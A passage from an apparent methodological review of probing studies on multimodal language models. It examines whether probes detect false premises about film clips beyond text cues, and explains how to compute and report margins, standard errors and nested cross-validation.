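| Qwen2.5-Omni | +6.0 | +4.3 | −1.0 | −4.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | +7.8 | +5.3 | −1.1 | −1.9 |
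| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | +5.4 | +3.3 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | +9.1 | +7.3 | −4.7 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | +10.0 | +6.4 | −4.5 | −6.4 |
| Average | +7.8 | +5.4 | −2.7 | −4.7 |

The residualised visual probes beat word counts by 3.3 to 7.3 points. On audio, all seven models fall below word counts, both before and after text is removed. Nguyen and colleagues write that "several" of the smaller models do so after the removal. This is hard to see from the headline figures because six of the seven models score above 75% on audio in the easier setup.

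The interpretation of these numbers depends on whether the wording was completely removed. If it was, the right baseline is the majority rate of 50%, and the film would account for 27 to 31 points on visual premises and the soundtrack for 15 to 20 points on audio premises. If much of the wording survived, the text baseline is the better comparison. The film's contribution could then be a few points, and the audio results would be no evidence that the soundtrack contributed.

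The audio margins could be negative even if the models use the soundtrack, because subtracting the text-only baseline also lowers the margin when a hidden state loses details of the wording. Conditional probing with word counts would avoid this problem.

### How to interpret a loss of one to four points

Removing text information lowered probe accuracy by 1.5 to 3.8 points on visual premises and by 0.8 to 4.0 points on audio premises. Nguyen and colleagues take the small visual loss as evidence that the probe detects more than surface features of the text. But the removal may have been incomplete, which would also keep the loss small. A single null-space projection can leave text information behind, and sentence embeddings miss some cues that word counts capture.

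A rough calculation shows what loss to expect. Suppose the hidden state contains a text cue and an independent film cue, both normally distributed with equal spread for true and false premises. For each accuracy, let *z* be the value below which a standard normal variable falls with that probability. The squares then add up:

$$z_{\text{both}}^2 = z_{\text{text}}^2 + z_{\text{film}}^2$$

The average raw accuracy on visual premises is 81.2%, so *z* is 0.886. If the hidden state contained everything that word counts capture (73.4%, or *z* = 0.625), removing it completely would leave

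$$z_{\text{film}} = \sqrt{0.886^2 - 0.625^2} \approx 0.63$$

or an accuracy of about 73.5%. If the removal took away only what the embedding baseline captures (66.8%), accuracy would be about 78.0%. The actual average after removal is 78.8%. On audio, the calculation with embeddings predicts 67.4%, and the actual average is 66.7%.

The losses are therefore about as large as we would expect if the procedure removed only the cues that sentence embeddings capture. But they could also be small because the hidden states contained little of the word-count cue to begin with, in which case the procedure may have removed the cues completely. None of the reported results shows which explanation is correct.

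The clearest test would be to repeat the procedure without the film. The team had already run the open models with either the picture or the sound removed to find out whether one interfered with the other. Removing the picture raised Qwen3-Omni's score on false audio premises by 14.4 points. However, they report probes only for runs with the full input. Probing the runs without the picture would have given a no-image control for the visual premises.

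The study also uses the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to hidden states from earlier layers. It needs no training on labels, so it can't learn which words tend to appear in false questions. In the seven models that rarely reject false premises, the probability of the correct rejection option never rose above 0.21 for visual premises or 0.06 for audio premises. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the mismatch signal fades before the output or lies in directions that the output layer doesn't use. The result would be the same if the trained probes were mostly using a cue in the wording. As the team notes, the logit lens is unreliable for many models, so this result isn't strong evidence against either explanation.

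### A model with near-perfect scores

The probes on Baichuan-Omni-1.5 are almost always right, and removing the text does not change their accuracy. They do best at the second layer, before the model can have done much to compare the question with the film. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to "raw modality encoder outputs that are trivially separable", meaning that the vectors from the video and audio encoders are already easy to tell apart.

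The clip alone can't explain the difference between true and false questions, because each false question uses the same clip as its true twin. The encoders receive the same video and sound, so they should produce the same output. The difference must come from the question, from how the model combines it with the clip, or from how the software processed the two sets of questions. The model seems unlikely to compare the question with the clip almost perfectly by the second layer, especially since it correctly rejects only 13.8% of false visual premises. An accidental difference in formatting or processing is a more likely cause, although the paper gives no evidence of one.

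The team leaves this model out of some of its summary statistics, but the anomaly may also reveal a flaw in the removal procedure. If the signal comes from the wording or an accident of processing, residualisation barely weakened a signal unrelated to the film, since accuracy fell only from 99.9% to 99.8%. That would be much like failing the planted-cue test described earlier. Finding the source of the signal would show whether the same problem affects the other models to a lesser degree.

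### Feeding the probe's output back

To test whether the models could use the signal, Nguyen and colleagues used it to adjust the models' answers. They trained a small neural network on the hidden states from 500 questions to estimate the probability of a false premise. They then raised the models' scores for options E and F, with larger increases when that probability was high and when the best of options A to D had a large lead. They tuned the strength of this adjustment by cross-validation on the other 1,500 questions.

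Balanced accuracy over true and false premises rose from 38.0% to 53.0% across the eight open models. Accuracy on false premises rose from about 11% to 54%, while accuracy on true premises fell from about 65% to 52%. The team concludes that the signal is useful and not an artefact of probing.

The hidden states in this experiment still contained the text, so the network could have learned the wording cues. For every model except Baichuan-Omni-1.5, the network's accuracy was between 70.2% and 72.3%, similar to the word-count baselines. The experiment lacks a control that repeats the intervention with a text classifier in place of the network.

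A model can also raise its balanced accuracy a lot just by rejecting more premises. A rule that rejects every premise, choosing E for questions about something visible and F for questions about something audible, gets every false premise right and every true one wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. This is higher than the original score of every open model and only 3 points below the average after the intervention.

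Now suppose a text classifier is right about a share *a* of the true premises and the same share of the false ones. Whenever it predicts a false premise, it replaces the model's answer with the appropriate rejection option. If its errors are unrelated to the model's, the balanced accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[64.6\,a + 100\,a + 11.4\,(1-a)\right]\%$$

With *a* = 0.72, this is 61%. An accuracy of 62% is enough to match the 53.0% from the intervention. The comparison somewhat favours the text classifier, because the team's method lets the model choose between E and F, and a classifier trained on only 500 questions would probably do worse than the published baselines. Still, a gain of 15 points could in principle come from the wording alone.

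The results by model don't fit the team's interpretation well either. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 has by far the most accurate network (97.0%) but the smallest gain (6.7 points). Its results also depend heavily on how the settings are chosen. Its accuracy on true premises after the intervention is 52.0% in one table and about 26% in another, although the balanced accuracies differ by only 2.4 points.

### The authors' own limitations and planned controls

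Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that generating the questions automatically introduced text cues, that the visual margin over word counts is only 3 to 7 points, and that the evidence on audio is weaker. They think the most useful control would be a text model fine-tuned on the questions, with the same grouped folds and tuned as carefully as the probe, but they leave this to future work. Such a model would probably be a stricter baseline than word counts, since it could use the fact that electronic music rarely resembles a jazz club. They also suggest having people write the false premises.

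They also note that the probe might detect general implausibility instead of the specific wrong detail. To test this, they propose changing a detail that the premise doesn't depend on and checking that the probe's output stays the same. They write that none of their claims depends on the outcome, which is true of the claim that some information is decodable. But if the probe responded just as strongly to irrelevant changes, it would be hard to argue that the hidden states encode a mismatch between the premise and the film.

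The comparison between vision and sound has two problems. The audio captions are more abstract than the visual ones, for example naming a style of music where a visual caption would name a colour, so the false audio premises may be harder to check against the clip. The team argues that the gap between visual and audio probes comes from multimodal processing, because that gap is larger than the 9.5-point gap for sentence embeddings. But for MiniCPM-o 2.6, the gap after residualisation is only 9.2 points.

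Other limitations are less central to the text problem. The dataset contains only film scenes, and the team hasn't tested the intervention on other data. Models from the Qwen family wrote the questions and some of the captions, which might give Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni an advantage.

### Similar findings with stronger text controls

Several other studies from 2026 report that models contain visual information their answers don't reflect. They examine still images instead of film, and some control for the text more directly by keeping the question the same and changing the image.

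*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models on images such as a blue banana, which models often describe as yellow. Linear probes recovered the visual attribute from early layers with an AUROC above 0.86, and did almost equally well whether the model's answer was right or wrong. A text-only baseline would help interpret that score, because an object's name may hint at the colour it was given in the image.

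Their other experiments compared each altered image with an ordinary one under the same question, so the wording can't explain the differences. In nine of the models, the researchers took hidden states from a run with the ordinary image and inserted them into a run with the altered one. Replacing the states of all tokens switched 60% to 84% of the answers from the visible colour to the usual one. Replacing only the image tokens switched 51% to 84%, and replacing only the text tokens switched at most 2%. This is good evidence that the image tokens carry colour information that affects the answer.

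*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic diagrams of nodes joined by arrows. Each task had one fixed question, such as the colour of node A, and the same number of diagrams for every answer, so the text carried no information about the label and chance was a suitable comparison. The researchers also trained the probes on diagrams without the node or arrow in question. Otherwise, the probes learned shortcuts such as reporting whatever colour was present in an image patch.

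Qwen3-VL 8B was only 53.9% accurate at naming the direction of an arrow and 55.9% accurate at judging whether a path of several arrows connected two nodes, where chance is 50%. Probes could decode both properties, but the evidence for paths is weak. Probe accuracy for paths was only slightly above chance, and some of the reported scores come from the most accurate of many positions in the hidden states, which can exceed chance by luck.

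The closest match to the film-clip study is *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026), which also probes the last prompt token. It uses 197 pairs of images. The question is the same for both images in a pair, but one image has been edited to change the correct count, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary images but only 6 of the edited ones.

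Small neural-network probes often decoded the correct count from the middle layers, even when the model answered with the usual count. For each pair of images, Zhou and colleagues subtracted the probe's output for the ordinary image from its output for the edited one, which cancels any preference that comes from the question alone. They measured how well this difference predicted the change in the model's answer scores. The association was weak in layers 12 to 23, with a slope of 0.12, and much stronger from layer 24 onwards, with a slope of 0.88. Inserting the hidden state from the edited image into the run with the ordinary one had little effect in the middle layers but shifted the scores towards the edited count in the late layers.

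*Bigger Is Not Better* (2026) also reports that linear probes find visual information that models fail to use, in this case across six model families. But it reports that larger models rely more on language priors, whereas Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found the opposite in InternVL2, where the visible colour prevailed over the usual one in 58% of cases at 8 billion parameters and 87% at 26 billion.

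These results make it more plausible that omnimodal models also contain visual information they don't use. They don't show that the film-clip probes detect it, because those probes compare different questions about the same clip. They also don't support the claim about sound, which none of these studies tested.

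## How to read a small margin

Suppose a residualised probe is 77% accurate on a balanced label and the best text-only baseline is 73% accurate. The conclusions we can draw from this 4-point margin depend on how much of the text the removal procedure took out and how precisely we can estimate the margin from the available items.

### The right floor

If the removal is complete, the floor is the majority rate, as explained earlier, and the probe is 27 points above it.

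If some of the wording may have survived, the floor is whatever accuracy a probe could reach with the surviving wording alone. Nobody knows this number, but it can't exceed *A\**, the accuracy of the best possible text predictor:

$$A_{\text{majority}} \;\le\; A_{\text{surviving text}} \;\le\; A^{*}, \qquad A_{\text{baseline}} \;\le\; A^{*}$$

A residualised accuracy above *A\**, the accuracy of the best text predictor, would show that the image contributes, even if the removal worked badly. But if the baseline scores 73% and the best text predictor would score 78%, a probe's 77% accuracy could come entirely from leftover wording. Beating the baseline is therefore informative only to the extent that the baseline is close to *A\**.

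As shown earlier, a residualised probe can also fall below the baseline even though the image contributes.

The table shows which conclusion each combination of scores supports, assuming the differences are larger than sampling error. "Image" also stands for video and sound. The third column applies if the removal passed the checks described earlier, including the run without the image.

| Raw probe | Residualised probe | If the removal passed its checks | If nobody checked the removal |
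|---|---|---|---|
| Above the baseline | Above the baseline | The image adds information | The image adds information only if the baseline is close to the best text predictor |
| Above the baseline | Between the majority rate and the baseline | The image adds information | Only the raw margin counts, and it also depends on the strength of the baseline |
| Below the baseline | Between the majority rate and the baseline | The image adds information, and the hidden state has probably lost some of the wording | No evidence either way |
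| Above the baseline | At the majority rate | The raw margin came from wording the baseline missed, or from visual information that overlaps with the wording | The same, or the removal deleted visual information |
| Below the baseline | At the majority rate | No sign of visual information beyond the text | The same, or the removal deleted visual information |
| Any score | Above the raw probe | The text was noise that hid a visual cue | Possibly a leak of text into the residual |

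In the film-clip study, the visual results belong in the first row and the audio results in the third. The last column applies to both.

### The standard error of a margin

The probe and the baseline classify the same items, so the items on which both are right or both are wrong don't affect the margin. Let *b* be the number of items that only the probe gets right and *c* the number that only the baseline gets right. With *n* items, the margin *m* and the share *d* of items on which the two differ in correctness are

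$$m = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad d = \frac{b+c}{n}$$

and the standard error of the margin is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{d - m^2}{n}}$$

For 1,000 items and *d* = 25%, the standard error of the margin is about 1.6 points. The 95% interval is the margin plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so a margin of 3.3 points has an interval of 0.2 to 6.4, and a margin of 7.3 points has an interval of 4.2 to 10.4. These two margins are the smallest and largest visual margins over word counts in the film-clip study, excluding the model with near-perfect scores.

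The two accuracies alone aren't enough to calculate this interval, because 76.7% and 73.4% are compatible with any *d* from 3.3% to 49.9%. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of items raises the standard error to 1.9 points and widens the interval to −0.5 to 7.1. The next table shows the effect of *d*. Its last column gives the largest *d* at which the margin would reach a one-sided p-value of 1 in 10,000, which matters below.

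| Margin (points) | Interval, *d* = 10% | Interval, *d* = 25% | Interval, *d* = 40% | Largest *d* for p < 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.4 to 5.2 | 0.2 to 6.4 | −0.6 to 7.2 | 8% |
| 5.0 | 3.1 to 6.9 | 1.9 to 8.1 | 1.1 to 8.9 | 18% |
| 7.3 | 5.4 to 9.2 | 4.2 to 10.4 | 3.4 to 11.2 | 39% |

The formula also gives the number of items a study needs. If the true margin is 3.3 points and *d* is 25%, the study needs about 1,800 independent items for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero. Smaller test sets are common. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the score of a single model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of 4 points.

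### Several questions about one clip

The formula above assumes the items are independent. Two questions about the same clip often aren't, because a dark or confusing clip can make both hard for the probe. Grouped cross-validation stops the probe from training on a clip it is tested on, but test items from the same clip can still be correlated.

For each item, let *e* be 1 if only the probe is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 otherwise. The standard error that allows for grouping adds up the deviations within each clip *g* before squaring them:

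$$SE_{\text{clip}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in g}(e_i - m)\Bigr)^{2}}$$

If every clip has *k* questions and the values of *e* within a clip have a correlation of ρ, this is approximately

$$SE_{\text{clip}} \approx SE\,\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With two questions per clip and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the 3.3-point margin rises from 1.6 to 1.8 points, and the interval becomes −0.2 to 6.8. With ten questions per clip, the same correlation nearly doubles the standard error.

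The correlation can also be negative, especially with twin questions. A text classifier that gives both twins the same answer always gets exactly one of them right, so it may beat the probe on one twin and lose to it on the other. A correlation of −0.3 would narrow the interval to between 0.7 and 5.9. The researcher can't tell in advance whether the grouped standard error will be larger or smaller, so she has to calculate it from the data.

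The difference can be large in ordinary evaluations of language models. *evalci* (2026) cites Miller's finding that grouped standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones when a test includes repeated answers to the same item. By the formula above, this requires at least ten related items per group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

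### McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap

McNemar's test asks whether *b* and *c* differ by more than chance allows. If the two classifiers are equally accurate, each item on which they differ is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin flip. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and values above 3.84 correspond to a p-value below 0.05. If the probe alone is right on 141 items and the baseline alone on 108, the statistic is 4.37 and the p-value is 0.037. The number of items on which they agree makes no difference.

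The test works for any two yes-or-no results on the same items. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) uses it to compare how two language models react to irrelevant details in physics problems. The details lowered only the first model's confidence on 42 groups of problems, and only the second model's on 9. The statistic is 21.35, with a p-value of about 4 in a million.

McNemar's test also assumes independent items. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) asked the same questions about synthesised and human recordings of 26 passages. One of their systems transcribed each recording and passed the text to a language model. On 126 questions whose answers weren't in the recordings, the system made up an answer 11.1% of the time with synthesised speech and 65.9% with human speech. For 72 questions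 it made up an answer only with human speech, and for 3 only with synthesised speech. No plausible correlation between questions could explain this difference.

A smaller result from the same study is less secure. A second system, which processed the audio directly, correctly answered 90.9% of 88 answerable questions with synthesised speech and 81.8% with human speech (p = 0.013). If the questions are spread evenly over the passages and correlate at 0.3 within each passage, the p-value rises to about 0.06.

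The paired bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. The researcher draws *n* items at random from the test set, with replacement, keeps both classifiers' results for each drawn item, and recalculates the margin. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the margins form the interval, and the share of margins at or below zero is a one-sided p-value. The method also works for AUROC, which isn't a count of correct items.

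To allow for grouping, she draws whole clips and keeps all their questions together. *A Calibrated Instrument* likewise keeps all paraphrases of a question together, and calls this the standard remedy for clustered data.

### A p-value below 1 in 10,000

Nguyen and colleagues report p-values below 1/10,000 from a paired bootstrap with 10,000 repetitions, so none of the resampled margins was zero or negative. They describe resampling individual questions and don't mention grouping them by clip. The table of residualised results doesn't include intervals or the number of items on which the classifiers differ.

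The smallest visual margin over word counts is 3.3 points. For that margin to give a p-value this low, the two classifiers would have to differ on only about 8% of the questions. If their errors were unrelated, they would differ on about 37%. A rate of 8% is possible, but it would mean that the residualised probe and a word counter make nearly the same mistakes, which would suggest that the probe was still using the wording.

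The p-value may be for a different comparison. The main text applies it to the margins over sentence embeddings for all questions and to the margins over word counts for visual questions. The appendix applies it only to the margins over embeddings, which are much larger. The smallest of these is 7.7 points, which reaches the threshold if the classifiers differ on no more than about 43% of the questions. Two classifiers with these accuracies and unrelated errors would differ on about 48%, so a modest overlap in their errors is enough to reach the threshold.

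The appendix version is therefore believable for all the models. The main-text version is plausible where the visual margin over word counts is largest but doubtful where it is smallest. Readers could tell from the number of discordant items for each model whether it holds.

### Errors that the p-value does not cover

A p-value of this kind describes the uncertainty from having a limited number of test items. It takes the two trained classifiers as given, so it doesn't cover biases in how the researcher chose or trained them.

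The first such bias comes from trying a probe at every layer and reporting the best score. If 28 layers all have a true accuracy of 79% and their errors are unrelated, the best score on 1,000 items will be about 2.6 points too high on average. In practice, layers of the same model share most of their errors. With a correlation of 0.9 between layers, the bias falls to about 0.8 points, a quarter of a 3.3-point margin.

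Choosing the layer on the test data instead of separate validation data inflates the reported peak, by an amount that varies widely between studies. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studied models that process recordings of electrical brain activity, the inflation was 0.034 on average and up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the model's output only because of this choice. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probed twelve layers per model, the inflation was 0.001 to 0.019.

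*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a negligible bias, with AUROC differences of +0.005 and −0.026 between the ordinary and the stricter procedure. But the ordinary procedure used a fixed number of dimensions instead of the best-scoring number, so the comparison is a weak test of how much choosing the best-scoring number inflates the score. According to research cited in *RobustModelMaker* (2026), this inflation grows with the number of settings searched and is worst with a few hundred items, a common size for probing datasets.

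The remedy is nested cross-validation, which *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes as two loops. In the outer loop, the researcher sets aside one fold of clips for testing. In the inner loop, she divides the remaining clips into folds and uses them to choose the layer and the penalty. She then trains the probe with those choices, scores it on the clips she set aside, and repeats the process for every outer fold. The resulting scores estimate the accuracy of the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. Nested cross-validation doesn't correct for a split that puts the same clip in both the training and test sets.

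*Character Information in Language Models* chose the layer for each test fold by its average score on the other folds. This takes less compute but is slightly less strict, because the probes behind those scores were trained partly on the test fold.

Nested cross-validation also shows how uncertain the best layer is. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), it selected layer 30 in 16 of 50 random splits of 444 programming tasks, and layer 29 in another 13. The highest point on a layer-by-layer accuracy curve is therefore not enough to show that information peaks at that layer.

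The film-clip study chose its layers using a probe that separated true from false premises across all 2,000 questions, then used those layers for the visual and audio probes. The questions overlap, so some bias is likely, but probably less than if the study had chosen the layer with the highest visual score.

Repeating cross-validation with new random splits doesn't provide new data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) applied the full probing procedure to random features unrelated to the label. Treating the results of five different splits as five independent measurements gave a significant result 22% to 37% of the time, at a nominal rate of 5%. Even without that mistake, the false positive rate was somewhat too high, because cross-validation makes scores vary more than the simple formula assumes. Running the same procedure on random features or shuffled labels shows how large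 a margin can arise by chance.

Unequal tuning of the probe and the baseline is another source of bias. The researcher can avoid it by tuning both in the same inner folds, with searches of similar size.

A shared baseline makes results from several models look more independent than they are. If a text classifier scores 2 points too low by chance on a set of questions, every model's margin over it is 2 points too high. If seven margins each had a standard error of 1.6 points and were independent, their average would have a standard error of 0.6 points. But margins that share a baseline might have a correlation of about 0.5, which would raise the standard error of the average to 1.2 points. The models also share the questions, which can raise the correlation further. To get an interval that accounts for this correlation, the researcher can calculate all seven margins on the same resampled clips,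 though testing the models on a new set of questions is better still.

A weak baseline is the most serious source of bias, because more data can't reduce that bias. The remedies are the stronger controls described earlier, such as a language model fine-tuned on the labels and a run without the image. Choosing the highest of several baselines on the test data slightly favours the baseline, so the resulting margin is conservative.

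### Two probes with published intervals

The physics study by Mishra and colleagues shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Its problems contain irrelevant details, such as the floor area of a laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. Each family has four versions of a problem that differ only in this detail, and a computer algebra program or an exact identity confirmed that the answer stays the same. A family is labelled positive if changing the detail can lower the probability that Qwen2.5-7B gives to the correct answer by a factor of at least 1.65. Of the 135 families in the comparison, 70 were positive.

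A probe on the last prompt token predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.760. A word-count classifier reached 0.651, so the probe's margin was 0.11. The team also trained a classifier on the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. That classifier needs no hidden states and scored 0.727. The probe's margin over it was 0.033, with a 95% interval of −0.074 to 0.141 when the team resampled whole families.

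The probe scored higher than the entropy classifier in 72% of the resamples, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.28. If the true margin is 0.033, the study would need about 1,400 families, ten times as many as it had, to bring the lower end of the interval to roughly zero. The ranking also depends on the metric. When both methods wrongly flagged 10% of the stable families, the probe missed more of the sensitive ones than the entropy classifier did (71.4% versus 64.3%).

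Adding the hidden states to a classifier with nine other features, including entropy and prompt length, is a form of conditional probing. It raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, a gain of 0.067 with an interval of −0.001 to 0.137. This gain is suggestive but inconclusive. It also differs from the margin of the probe alone, which would be 0.055.

These intervals don't account for all the uncertainty. The probe's layer was chosen as the best of 28, and the intervals aren't adjusted for that choice. The split kept each family together, but 71% of the held-out families shared a cluster of similar templates with families in the training set. In a stricter test that held out whole areas of physics, the AUROC was 0.750. With shuffled labels, which should give about 0.5, the same test averaged 0.734. If that figure is right, the procedure can produce most of its score without any real signal.

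Nesterenko and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2-Audio would make up an answer to a question the recording doesn't answer. They tried four layers and four ways of selecting or averaging hidden states, for sixteen configurations. The best one used the last prompt token at layer 16 and had an AUROC of 0.773, with an interval of 0.671 to 0.863. Averaging over the text tokens at layer 32 gave 0.747, with an interval of 0.616 to 0.860.

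The intervals are wide because the model avoids making up an answer on only 25 of the 235 questions. Adding more questions on which it does make one up would hardly narrow the intervals. The researchers acknowledge that the best of sixteen scores is biased upwards, and they put more trust in the overall pattern, in which several configurations scored between 0.73 and 0.77. They had fixed the four layers in advance. They also grouped the questions by passage. On their data, an ungrouped split could give an AUROC near 1.0 where a grouped one was close to chance.

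For comparison, the team measured semantic entropy, which is how much the meaning of ten sampled answers varies. It scored 0.506, with an interval of 0.405 to 0.600, so the probe clearly captures information that semantic entropy misses. But the paper reports neither a classifier on the question text nor a run without the audio. Averaging over the audio tokens gave scores between 0.319 and 0.568. The successful configurations all included text positions, and a classifier given only the questions might do nearly as well, a possibility that the probe's interval does not address.

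### What a report should contain

A reader can judge a small margin if the report includes the following:

- The number of items and clips, the size of each class and the majority rate.
- The accuracy of the raw probe, the residualised probe and every text baseline, all on the same items and folds.
- The settings tried for the probe and for each baseline, and the data used to choose between them.
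- The score at every layer, along with the score from nested cross-validation.
- The residualised accuracy without the image, and how well the removed text features can still be predicted from the residual.
- For each model and baseline, the number of items that only the probe gets right and the number that only the baseline gets right.
- An interval for each margin that allows for several questions about one clip, and a clear statement of which comparison each p-value refers to.
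- The number of models, label definitions and removal methods tried, including those that didn't work.
- The prediction of every classifier for every item, with clip identifiers, so that readers can recalculate the margins and intervals themselves.
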